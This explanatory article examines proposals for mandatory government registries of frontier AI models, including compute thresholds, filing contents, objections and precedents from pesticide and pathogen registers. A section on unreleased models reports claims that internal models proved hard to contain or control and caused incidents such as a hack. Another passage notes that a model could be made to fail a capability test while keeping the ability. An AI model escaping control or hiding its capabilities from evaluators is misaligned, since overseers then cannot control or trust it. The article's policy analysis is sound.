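# Mandatory Registration of Frontier AI Models

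## What registering an AI model means

Mandatory registration of frontier AI models requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to enter themselves, their models or both on a government record. Some versions also ban training, releasing or using an unregistered model. Laws in China, the European Union and New York include parts of this idea, and governments have long kept similar records of cars, companies, medical devices and lawyers. Supporters argue that a government cannot regulate what it does not know about, while critics doubt that officials would learn much of what matters from a record.

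### Frontier models and what outsiders know about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer gradually adjusts while processing text, images and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a sales campaign, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Companies that train large general-purpose models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Some sell access over the internet and keep the weights private, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

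A safety regulator can test a new car by buying one and crashing it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that outsiders could study most older technologies by taking the product apart or reading the patent, and could use published physics or chemistry to predict how it would behave. Frontier models are much harder to study from outside, because trade secret law and employees' confidentiality agreements cover how companies build them, and academic researchers cannot afford to train their own copies. An official can question a chatbot like anyone else, but cannot tell from the answers what filters the company has added, which version of the model replied, or whether the company changed it the next day. Unless a law requires companies to disclose more, governments know largely what the companies choose to tell them.

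AI developers publish fairly little about their models on average. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of public disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index used rewritten questions and added new companies, but some firms did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computation figure in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happened to their models after release. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, six companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model itself.

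The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Notification, registration and licensing

Politicians and companies use these three words loosely. The terms differ in what happens to a developer that does not comply and in whether the authority can say no.

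Notification, or reporting, is a duty to give a regulator specified information. A developer that fails to report may be fined, but its model remains legal to run, and the regulator has no application to refuse. California, for example, requires large developers to send a state emergency office an assessment of the risks from using their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

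Registration goes further because it makes it unlawful to act without being on the record. In the United States, a person who agrees to act as the agent of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not do the work without registering. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, even if the work is harmless. In a pure registration regime, the authority cannot reject a complete and truthful filing, but it may have the power to remove an entry later. After this de-registration, the registrant must stop the activity.

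Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority has assessed and approved the applicant. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must submit its trial results and draft labelling to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA then conducts a long review, sometimes inspects the factory, and may refuse approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, with companies releasing frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe.

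Registration can be hard to distinguish from licensing in practice. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study by lawyers and computer scientists, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by how much judgement they involve. Licensing requires serious review and deliberation, while registration is closer to ticking a box. But some regimes called registration work as licensing, they add, such as American pesticide registration, where the agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product. There is also disagreement over whether a voluntary scheme can amount to licensing. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution notes, expressly ruled out reading it as mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing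 System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Such a dispute can be settled by looking at what happens to a company that declines to take part.

Registration was proposed early in the debate about frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, named registration and reporting as one of three building blocks for regulating these models. The other two were a process for writing safety standards and a way to make developers comply with them. The paper supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Its passage on what regulators need to see discusses voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, but does not specify what form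 a register should take.

### Five choices

A registration law must specify what has to be registered, when the duty to register begins, what the registrant must disclose, who may read the register, and the consequences of being unregistered.

The register can list developers, models or both. American makers of medical devices, for instance, register their companies and also list each device they sell. Listing models gives each system a fixed name. Guha and colleagues observe that without one, regulators may struggle to tell which system an incident report concerns or which developer to contact. A list of firms alone would also not tell an official which model a hospital is using. Listing developers is simpler, since companies change their models often. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers rather than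 particular models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that rules aimed at the firm could cover every model it builds, including those it never releases, along with its research and security practices.

The duty to register can begin at release, at the first internal use, or at the start of training. Release is the easiest of these to observe, but it comes last. By then the company may have used the model internally for some time, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that thieves can steal a model before its release. A register triggered by release would also omit any model that a company keeps for itself. Registration at the start of training gives the most warning, but the developer can then describe only the planned training run and must guess the finished model's capabilities. When the European Union's rules took effect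 in August 2025, the European Commission (2025) expected notice even from companies that were still training, or only planning, models in its highest-risk class.

Guha and colleagues found that most proposals would have developers describe a model's architecture, size, training method and training data. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) adds the hardware, the security around the weights and the results of the developer's own tests. Some disclosures are much harder to check than others. An official can quickly verify a company's address, but checking a claim about training data may require an audit that the agency has neither the staff nor the legal power to carry out.

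Proposals differ on who may read the record. It could be open to anyone, like the American register of clinical trials, which exists partly to inform patients and doctors, or only to the government, like tax returns. A public record would let researchers and customers catch false statements, but it would also show competitors and foreign intelligence services whatever the companies had disclosed. McKernon and colleagues favour confidentiality, and Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people.

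Guha and colleagues report broad agreement among proposals that nobody should be allowed to operate or use an unregistered model. A milder law could impose only a fine. Whatever the penalty, officials have to be willing to impose it. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55% broke the federal rules on reporting results. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but the agencies had avoided imposing them.

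### What a register can do

A register can serve three functions, which make very different demands on the law. The most modest is to inform the regulator about who is building frontier models, how large those models are, and what their developers know about the risks. A duty to notify the regulator can do this too, if companies comply.

A register can also be used to keep unregistered models off the market, but only if somebody checks whether a model is registered. This works for cars because every car carries a number plate that a police officer can read. A model reached over the internet has no equivalent identifier unless the law or the industry creates one.

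The third function of registration is to impose conditions, which are restrictions the registrant must follow to stay registered. Professional registers have long worked this way, and Hadfield describes how the state can punish a practitioner who violates standards by taking away the privilege of practising. Conditions can also vary with risk. The FDA attaches extra duties to riskier medical devices, such as surveillance after sale. For a frontier model, the conditions might restrict which customers may use it or the countries where the company may offer it.

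If leaving a model unregistered has few consequences, a company loses little by breaking the conditions of its registration. The conditions also depend on the company's ability to control who uses the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a customer in a forbidden country, but not once it has published the weights.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

A registration law has to define which models it covers. American and European rules have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than capability. A developer cannot measure capability before training, and researchers have no agreed way of turning "could help cause a catastrophe" into a number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training, the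 firm that rents out the computers can confirm the figure without learning trade secrets, and it rises roughly in step with both capability and cost. The paper recommends compute only as a first filter, since some small models are dangerous and some large ones are not.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as a multiplication or an addition. The total number of operations is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

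For many language models there is a short estimate, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

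Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10^25, so the training run triggers the European duty. It would not have triggered the American federal duty, which had a threshold of 10^26. A 2023 executive order introduced that threshold, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

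The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Training the example model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second would take about 53 days. Developers may use either method if they believe the answer is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that gives a range of 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, all of it above the European threshold. A model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 could fall on either side.

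The short formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain separate groups of parameters and send each token through only a few of those groups. The Commission's general rule counts the operations the computer actually performs, so the formula for a sparse model uses only its active parameters, those in use for any one token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion of them at a time, its training compute would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, although its weights file would be just as large.

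The formula also covers only the main training run. The Commission wants developers to include the computation used to refine the model with further training and to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discarded. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main run. In 2024 they estimated that later refinement usually took about 1% as much computation as the main run, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, which they considered too little to justify measuring computation again after each round.

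## The proposal for a national registry of large models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments keep a confidential record of the largest AI models and ban the use of any large model missing from it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the essay in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. The three complained that even AI companies could only guess what their competitors were building. They also thought it undemocratic that only executives who answer to shareholders had full information about such a consequential technology.

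### How the 2023 proposal would work

A government would first set a threshold based on both a model's size (parameters or training compute) and its capabilities. The proposal suggested a level near or slightly above GPT-4, so the registry would have started almost empty and filled as companies trained the next generation of models. In the United States, a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. The proposal also suggested that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow a start without new legislation.

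A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The government would keep the filing confidential, and the developer would not have to hand over the weights or the training data files. Inadequate or deceptive filings would bring substantial penalties, with de-registration as the minimum.

The proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Only developers would have to register, but the ban would apply to the companies, individuals and public bodies that buy access to models. This ban gives de-registration its force, because every customer would have to stop using a model once the government removed it from the registry. Hadfield and colleagues call de-registration the minimum penalty, but for a model with millions of users it could easily be the harshest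 one available. Hospitals and banks would lose a working tool because its developer had given the government false information. A regulator might well hesitate to de-register such a model, and would need milder penalties to use first.

The proposal imposed no duties beyond registration and set no conditions on who could use a registered model or where. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would have put details of models in a public database and added substantive requirements. They expected a register to help officials enforce existing export controls and the ban on biological weapons, and they saw it as a first step towards licensing models for some uses, such as managing the power grid.

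### Customers as checkers

A small government office cannot watch every company that sells access to an AI model. The ban on using unregistered models gives some of that work to buyers, who risk a penalty if they choose one. Hadfield and colleagues said only that customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration. McKernon and colleagues (2024) described how buyers might check registration, drawing on rules in other fields. American pharmacies must verify that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers face penalties if they knowingly hire people without the right to work.

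Under their design, the government would give each registered model a unique identifier and let anyone search for it, while keeping the rest of the file confidential. The developer would also receive a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. A hospital buying scheduling software built on a large model could ask the software company for the identifier and look it up. Because the software company could be fined too, it would want a written guarantee from the developer. McKernon and colleagues expected this to work best between businesses and saw little point in prosecuting every member of the public who used a chatbot. They suggested giving customers 6 to 12 months to learn the rules before the duty began.

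These checks would establish only that an entry exists. A hospital cannot tell whether the developer described the training data truthfully, or whether the model it is using is the one on the certificate. If a model is not listed, the buyer may not know whether its developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to show large customers that a smaller model was exempt, but most buyers would have to take the seller's word for it. Open-weight models are even harder to check, since someone who downloads the weights may never deal with a seller. De-registering a model would not remove copies already downloaded.

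### The 2024 design

McKernon, Hadfield and two co-authors wrote their design in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. They gave the register four objectives: to let governments monitor frontier models, to identify which models a rule applies to, to provide evidence for new rules, and to build technical expertise among officials. To build that expertise, they wanted the government to run the register itself, with little outsourcing. They pointed to the American aviation regulator, which had let Boeing certify parts of its own work before a string of technical failures and crashes.

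Their example thresholds would require registration of any model that met at least one of these conditions:

- 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- 10^14 tokens of training data
- 10^12 active parameters
- 10^23 FLOP, for a model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or shown to make dangerous work in one easier

The high-risk fields were nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself. The separate thresholds matter because a model can reach one without reaching the others. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens would use about 6 × 10^11 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the general compute threshold, but the model would still have to be registered because of the amount of training data. The high-risk threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and is less compute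 than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A government that applied it to every model shown to help with cyberattacks could have to register a very large number of models.

The table below sets out what a developer would file and what the design leaves out.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it would not have to file |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model | Legal name, emergency contact, a unique name for each version, and whether it is on the market | Revenue, ownership and major customers, which a government could add |
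| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, data or code | |
| Size | Total and active parameters | |
| Training compute | FLOP for the main run and all later training, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text, images or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, kinds of layers and major innovations | Enough detail for a rival to copy it |
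| Hardware | Total computing speed and the name of any cloud provider | Locations of data centres |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Proof of meeting a compulsory standard |
| Testing | Methods and results of the developer's own tests | Results of any compulsory test |
| Uses | Main purpose and major alternative uses found during development | A complete list of possible uses |
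| Monitoring | What the company watches for after release and when it would alert the government | |

The required list does not include which customers or countries have access to a model, and major customers appear only among the optional items. A regulator could use the registry to learn that a powerful model existed and whom to contact about it, but would need more information to restrict who uses it.

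To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar versions of a model into a family. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by about 20%, or if it had powerful new capabilities. For example, if the largest registered version had 500 billion parameters, one with 550 billion might only need its name added to the list, while one with 650 billion would need a full filing. Developers would also confirm or update their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that reliable tests for powerful capabilities did not yet exist, so a new version of the same size could be much more dangerous than earlier ones without triggering a full filing.

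The proposal left out licensing and compulsory safety standards because AI testing and security practices were still immature. Requiring a particular safety test might give the public false confidence in a model that passed it. Collecting the results of tests companies already ran would be cheaper, and might show which tests were worth requiring later.

Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier deadlines, but thought that early filings would be less reliable and would burden companies that try out many models and release few. Public release exposes a model to far more people, some of whom will find uses its developer did not foresee. They conceded that a model can also do harm before release, such as when a company loses control of it during testing. In the long run they wanted governments to have insight into models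 during development too, which would require more staff and more cooperation from companies.

### Can regulators govern what they cannot see?

The case for a register rests on an argument that Hadfield and colleagues make in prose. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Governments know about frontier models only what developers choose to tell them.
2. Without knowing who builds these models and what they can do, governments cannot enforce existing laws well or write good new ones.
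3. Compulsory registration would supply much of the missing knowledge.
4. Registration costs little enough to be worth doing before other regulation.

If all four are true, governments should begin by creating a register.

Governments depended heavily on voluntary disclosure when the essay appeared. The European Union, New York and California have since made some disclosures compulsory, so the first premise is now too strong as a general claim. It still describes a difficulty with models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot even query.

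How much a government needs to know about a model depends on the law it is enforcing. A prosecutor can charge someone with making a biological weapon without knowing how many parameters their chatbot had, but an official enforcing a limit on which countries may use a model needs to know that the model exists and who controls it. Guha and colleagues think the benefits of registration are clearest when officials can link the information to a decision they have to make. They agree that governments know too little. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of their critique, advises policymakers to improve the government's understanding of AI risks before rushing into regulation. Cuéllar co-wrote both the registry proposal and the longer critique, which may explain why the two sides disagree more about the remedy than the problem.

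It is harder to show that a register would supply the right knowledge. Developers can easily report parameters and FLOP, but officials want to know how dangerous a model is, which is much harder to measure. Guha and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities can also improve substantially after release. Users can train it further, find better ways to prompt it or connect it to other software. An official might correctly decide that a model falls below a capability threshold, then learn months later that a new tool has raised it above that threshold.

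Compute thresholds also become less useful over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25, and stay off the register. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that most frontier AI rules assume progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. As developers find other ways to improve models, regulators can learn less from the size of that stage. Caputo proposes more transparency and a search for other technical bottlenecks that governments could monitor, so the argument is more against a fixed threshold than against a register.

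Registration may make companies' reports more accurate. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. AI companies might similarly keep better internal records if they had to sign a filing. But a hedge fund's returns are much easier to define than an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so the improvement could be smaller.

On cost, Guha and colleagues prefer incident reporting and independent audits of companies' claims. They think incident reporting would need little technical capacity in government and would keep up with new risks. But it would work better with a register, because officials need to know which model each report concerns. Their criticism therefore leaves the case for a basic list of developers and models largely intact. The case for collecting long technical files is weaker unless someone in government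 can check them and has a decision to base on them.

### Objections and replies

Governments can punish harm without a register. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a system that polices illegal uses of AI without regulating its development. Hadfield and colleagues themselves note that existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling uses of these models. Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as an example. In 2023, researchers at MIT asked students without scientific training to test whether chatbots could help them start a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and companies unlikely to screen DNA orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia, and thought inspecting laboratories and DNA suppliers might do more good than regulating chatbots. Their comparison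 concerned the chatbots of 2023, and a stronger model could provide much more help than Wikipedia does.

McKernon and colleagues reply that punishment needs an identifiable defendant. Companies name an agent to receive legal papers when they incorporate, and an AI register would likewise require each developer to have a legal entity and a contact. That is useful, although large AI companies are not hard to find. A better reply is that punishment comes too late for some harms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* makes this argument about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. A register cannot prevent a catastrophe by itself, but it could give officials time to act if they had the power to.

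One objection to the registry is that only honest companies will register. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most registrants will mean no harm, but answer that a simple, cheap duty separates cooperative developers from evasive ones, and that the police can then look more closely at the evasive ones. This works only if the police learn about an unregistered model some other way, because the registry has no record of it. Customers, cloud companies and former employees might report it, but a developer abroad that sells to nobody in the country could go unnoticed.

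Companies can also avoid registration legally. After the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues expect similar behaviour around an AI threshold, and warn that a developer could make a model fail a qualifying test while keeping the ability being tested. Some avoidance would be welcome if it led companies to build less dangerous models, but an official who sees a model just below the threshold may not be able to tell whether the company limited its abilities or hid them. A well-meaning, registered company could also build something dangerous by mistake, which sorting good companies from bad ones would not prevent.

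A regulator needs staff to make use of the data it collects. Guha and colleagues report that the US Department of Justice had listed one attorney for its work on civil rights and AI and requested 24 full-time staff. They also note that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000, and that even a small proportion of these could swamp a register. McKernon and colleagues avoid most of that burden with a high threshold. In mid-2024, they knew of no model that had used 10^26 FLOP. They also hope that running the register would train officials. It might, if the agency had money to hire people capable of questioning a filing. With two or three clerks, the government would have developers' contact details and a set of untested claims.

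*Thieves and foreign spies would target the register.* Sensitive records and sites have been breached before. In 2015 hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on government employees, and a nun and two pacifists once spent several hours inside a facility storing 100 tons of enriched uranium. McKernon and colleagues take the risk seriously, and their main defence is to collect less information. Their design omits the locations of data centres and the details of model architecture. Excluding the model weights matters most. A stolen filing could still help a competitor, or show an attacker which company has the weakest security.

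A bill that the American senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would take the opposite approach to weights. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would create a public registry of frontier models and separately require companies to give the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, access to each model at least 21 days before release. This would include the weights and the software needed to run them. The agency could test the model itself rather than rely on a written description, but the government would have to guard far more valuable material than under the 2023 or 2024 designs.

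*Registration leads to licensing, which favours large companies.* Guha and colleagues warn that lawmakers tend to combine registration with stricter measures, and that demanding requirements would concentrate development in large organisations. They suspect some companies support regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Extensive filing requirements could also burden the academic and open-source researchers who produced much of what the public knows about large models, leaving the government less informed than before.

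McKernon and colleagues insist that their register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But their paper lists licensing, compulsory off switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models among the things a register could make possible later. Hadfield and colleagues explicitly call registration a foundation for licensing. Critics are therefore right that a register makes licensing easier, but it does not make licensing inevitable. In the United States, a law requiring approval before release would face challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* identifies questions under administrative law and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. As for whether registration favors incumbents, a company that can pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run can afford to register it. The burden would become a serious concern if governments lowered the threshold or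 added expensive tests, and either change would affect small developers first.

### Models that companies never release

The release trigger looked reasonable when companies released their best models fairly quickly. It has been much harder to defend since Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

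The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

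Under the 2024 design, neither company would have to register such a model unless it planned to offer it to the public. Officials would see the weaker models in the register, but not those that worried the companies' own staff. The 2023 proposal is less clear, because it bans using an unregistered model's services as well as deploying the model. A government could read the ban on use as covering a company's own employees, but Hadfield and colleagues wrote about buyers and did not discuss internal use.

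The reasons for waiting until release are weaker than they seem. McKernon and colleagues worried about companies that train many experimental models, citing GPT-3, which began as eight models of very different sizes. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded all eight. Their other concern, that early information is unreliable, could be met by collecting it in stages. A developer could report the planned compute and security measures when a large training run begins, add test results before employees start using the model widely, and complete the file before release. This would add paperwork, but only for a few very expensive models.

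Enforcement would be the main difficulty. The ban on use relies on customers to check the register, but internal models have no customers. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud company may notice a very large training run, but a developer with its own data centres can keep one secret. Officials would need inspections or employees willing to report the models. Employees and others close to the companies told Axios about these models.

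King & Spalding report that Warner's bill, still pending in 2026, would require companies to register a model before introducing it into commerce, so it would probably not cover models kept entirely for internal use. It would at least define frontier models by what they can do, or could do after modification, instead of by compute. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

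A rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would register companies instead of models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large frontier developers would register with a federal under secretary, who would keep a public list of them. The developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers decisions about internal use, and have an independent audit every year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill counts what a company spends on AI as well as what it earns, so it could cover laboratories with little revenue. Its author hopes to learn more about Safe Superintelligence, a company last valued at $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it became law, officials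 would know which companies to ask about unreleased models, but they could not learn from the list whether a particular model existed.

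## Registers for pesticides, pathogens and chemicals

McKernon and colleagues drew on several older government registers of dangerous goods when designing their register for AI models. American pesticide law restricts who may use a registered product. The American register of dangerous pathogens adds background checks on named people, and the European Union's chemicals law requires companies to supply safety data before selling their products. These registers have run long enough to show which conditions work, although they cover physical substances rather than files like AI models.

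### Pesticides that only certified people may use

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) makes it unlawful to sell a pesticide that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not registered. The Senate Agriculture Committee's text of the law, *FIFRA* (2012), requires a manufacturer to submit the complete formula, the full label with directions for use, every claim it will make for the product and, if the EPA asks, the tests behind those claims. As in other forms of licensing, the EPA can refuse to register a product after weighing its risks against its economic, social and environmental benefits.

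Safety tests are expensive, so FIFRA has rules for sharing the data. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, a rival may rely on the original company's data only with permission. After that, a rival can use the data if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator can settle the price. Once the data are 15 years old, rivals can use them without paying. A model register could similarly let a company that further trains someone else's model cite the original developer's filing and report only what it had changed.

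The manufacturer also asks the EPA to classify the product for general use, restricted use or both. EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report* describes restricted products as ones that could harm users, bystanders or the environment without extra precautions. The public cannot buy them, and only a certified applicator or someone working under one may use them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the EPA can also restrict a product's packaging, its distribution or the qualifications of its users. The label makes these conditions binding on users, because FIFRA bans using a pesticide in a way that is inconsistent with its label. In the EPA's example, a grower may not legally treat grapes with a product registered for apples.

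Dealers, not the EPA, check most buyers. They follow their state's rules on sales, records and reports, and some states accept only their own certificates, as the EPA notes. States issue most certificates. There are about 1 million certified applicators, according to *FIFRA Roadmap 2.0* (2025) by AAPCO, the association of state pesticide officials. Where a state has no record-keeping rule, the U.S. Code requires applicators of restricted products to record what they used, how much, where and roughly when, and to keep the record for two years.

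These checks have gaps. A dealer may sell a restricted product to an uncertified person if a certified applicator will apply it, and the U.S. Code does not require a supervising applicator to be present when an assistant sprays. States can certify farmers who treat their own crops once they complete a form. The EPA may ask those farmers to take training, but the U.S. Code does not let it require an exam.

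Certification also does little to prevent harm from a product that is harmful even when trained people use it. Dicamba, a weedkiller, can evaporate after spraying and drift onto neighbouring crops. In 2017 the EPA limited the versions sprayed over growing soybeans and cotton to certified applicators and required special training. The EPA still received about 3,500 reports of damage in the 2021 season. Similarly, limiting a frontier model to vetted customers would help against malicious users, but would help much less if the model behaves dangerously no matter who uses it.

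The EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, as PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136a* summarises, and manufacturers must report new evidence of harm between reviews. The agency can cancel a registration or take the milder step of moving a product from general to restricted use. If it cancels, U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* allows shops and farmers to use up their existing stocks with the agency's permission. Similar options would help with an AI model that hospitals and banks depend on. Instead of cutting off every customer at once, a regulator could limit the model to approved users, or stop new sales and give existing customers six months to switch.

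Under FIFRA, a shop that unknowingly sells an unregistered pesticide can avoid a penalty if it has a signed guarantee from its supplier, who becomes liable instead. Software companies that build on frontier models could benefit from the same protection. However, FIFRA limits it to goods that the shop received in the same unbroken package, and a model has no package. The EPA can also take a sample of a pesticide and compare it with the registered formula. If they differ, the EPA can order the owner to stop selling the product, and the government can ask a court to seize it. A company that rents access to a model has no such sample to test.

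### Background checks for people who handle pathogens

The American government keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The list includes the avian influenza virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A 2002 law, passed the year after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, requires laboratories to register before they possess, use or transfer a select agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the register together.

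A laboratory must name everyone who will have access, and the FBI checks each of them. Federal law bars several categories of people, including:

- anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- anyone whom a court has committed to a mental institution
- citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents

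The Federal Select Agent Program is a useful precedent for rules on who may use a frontier model, including rules based on nationality. It had 8,902 active clearances in 2024 and denied access to 18 people. The number of denials does not show how many barred people never applied.

A model register could require similar checks on the employees who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards, a small group whose names the company already knows. Running FBI checks on every user of a popular chatbot would be a much larger task and more intrusive.

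The pathogen register is also short enough for inspectors to visit most of the organisations on it every year. In 2024 it listed 230, more than a third of them academic, and the Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections. Its *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* counts 3,446 breaches of the rules between 2019 and 2023. Three quarters were of low severity, but 164 were classed as serious, meaning that they posed an immediate threat to health or needed systemic improvement. Biosafety was the most common subject.

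The average number of breaches per inspection fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023. Laboratories may have become safer, but the inspections also changed. The program made 90 unannounced visits in 2019, none in 2021 and 81 in 2023. Serious breaches rose from 12 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, as unannounced visits returned. But there were 34 serious breaches in 2021, when inspectors announced every visit, so unannounced visits cannot explain the whole pattern.

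Inspectors can stop a dangerous practice without closing a whole laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that a suspension can cover a single pathogen, one scientist's work or one area of the building. An AI regulator could similarly halt one model, or one risky kind of training, while the rest of the company carried on. The pathogen program rarely needs to suspend or revoke a registration, and it did neither in 2024.

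The inspections cover only the laboratories that have registered. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) describes at least 100 occasions since 2003 when an organisation found a select agent that it was not registered to hold. Many samples came from studies whose researchers had left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for them. Some had outdated names on the label. Others were in laboratories that had stopped using them, in some cases decades before the rules existed. The organisations reported these finds themselves, so nobody knows how many samples remain. AI companies could easily have similar leftovers, such as old copies of a model saved partway through training.

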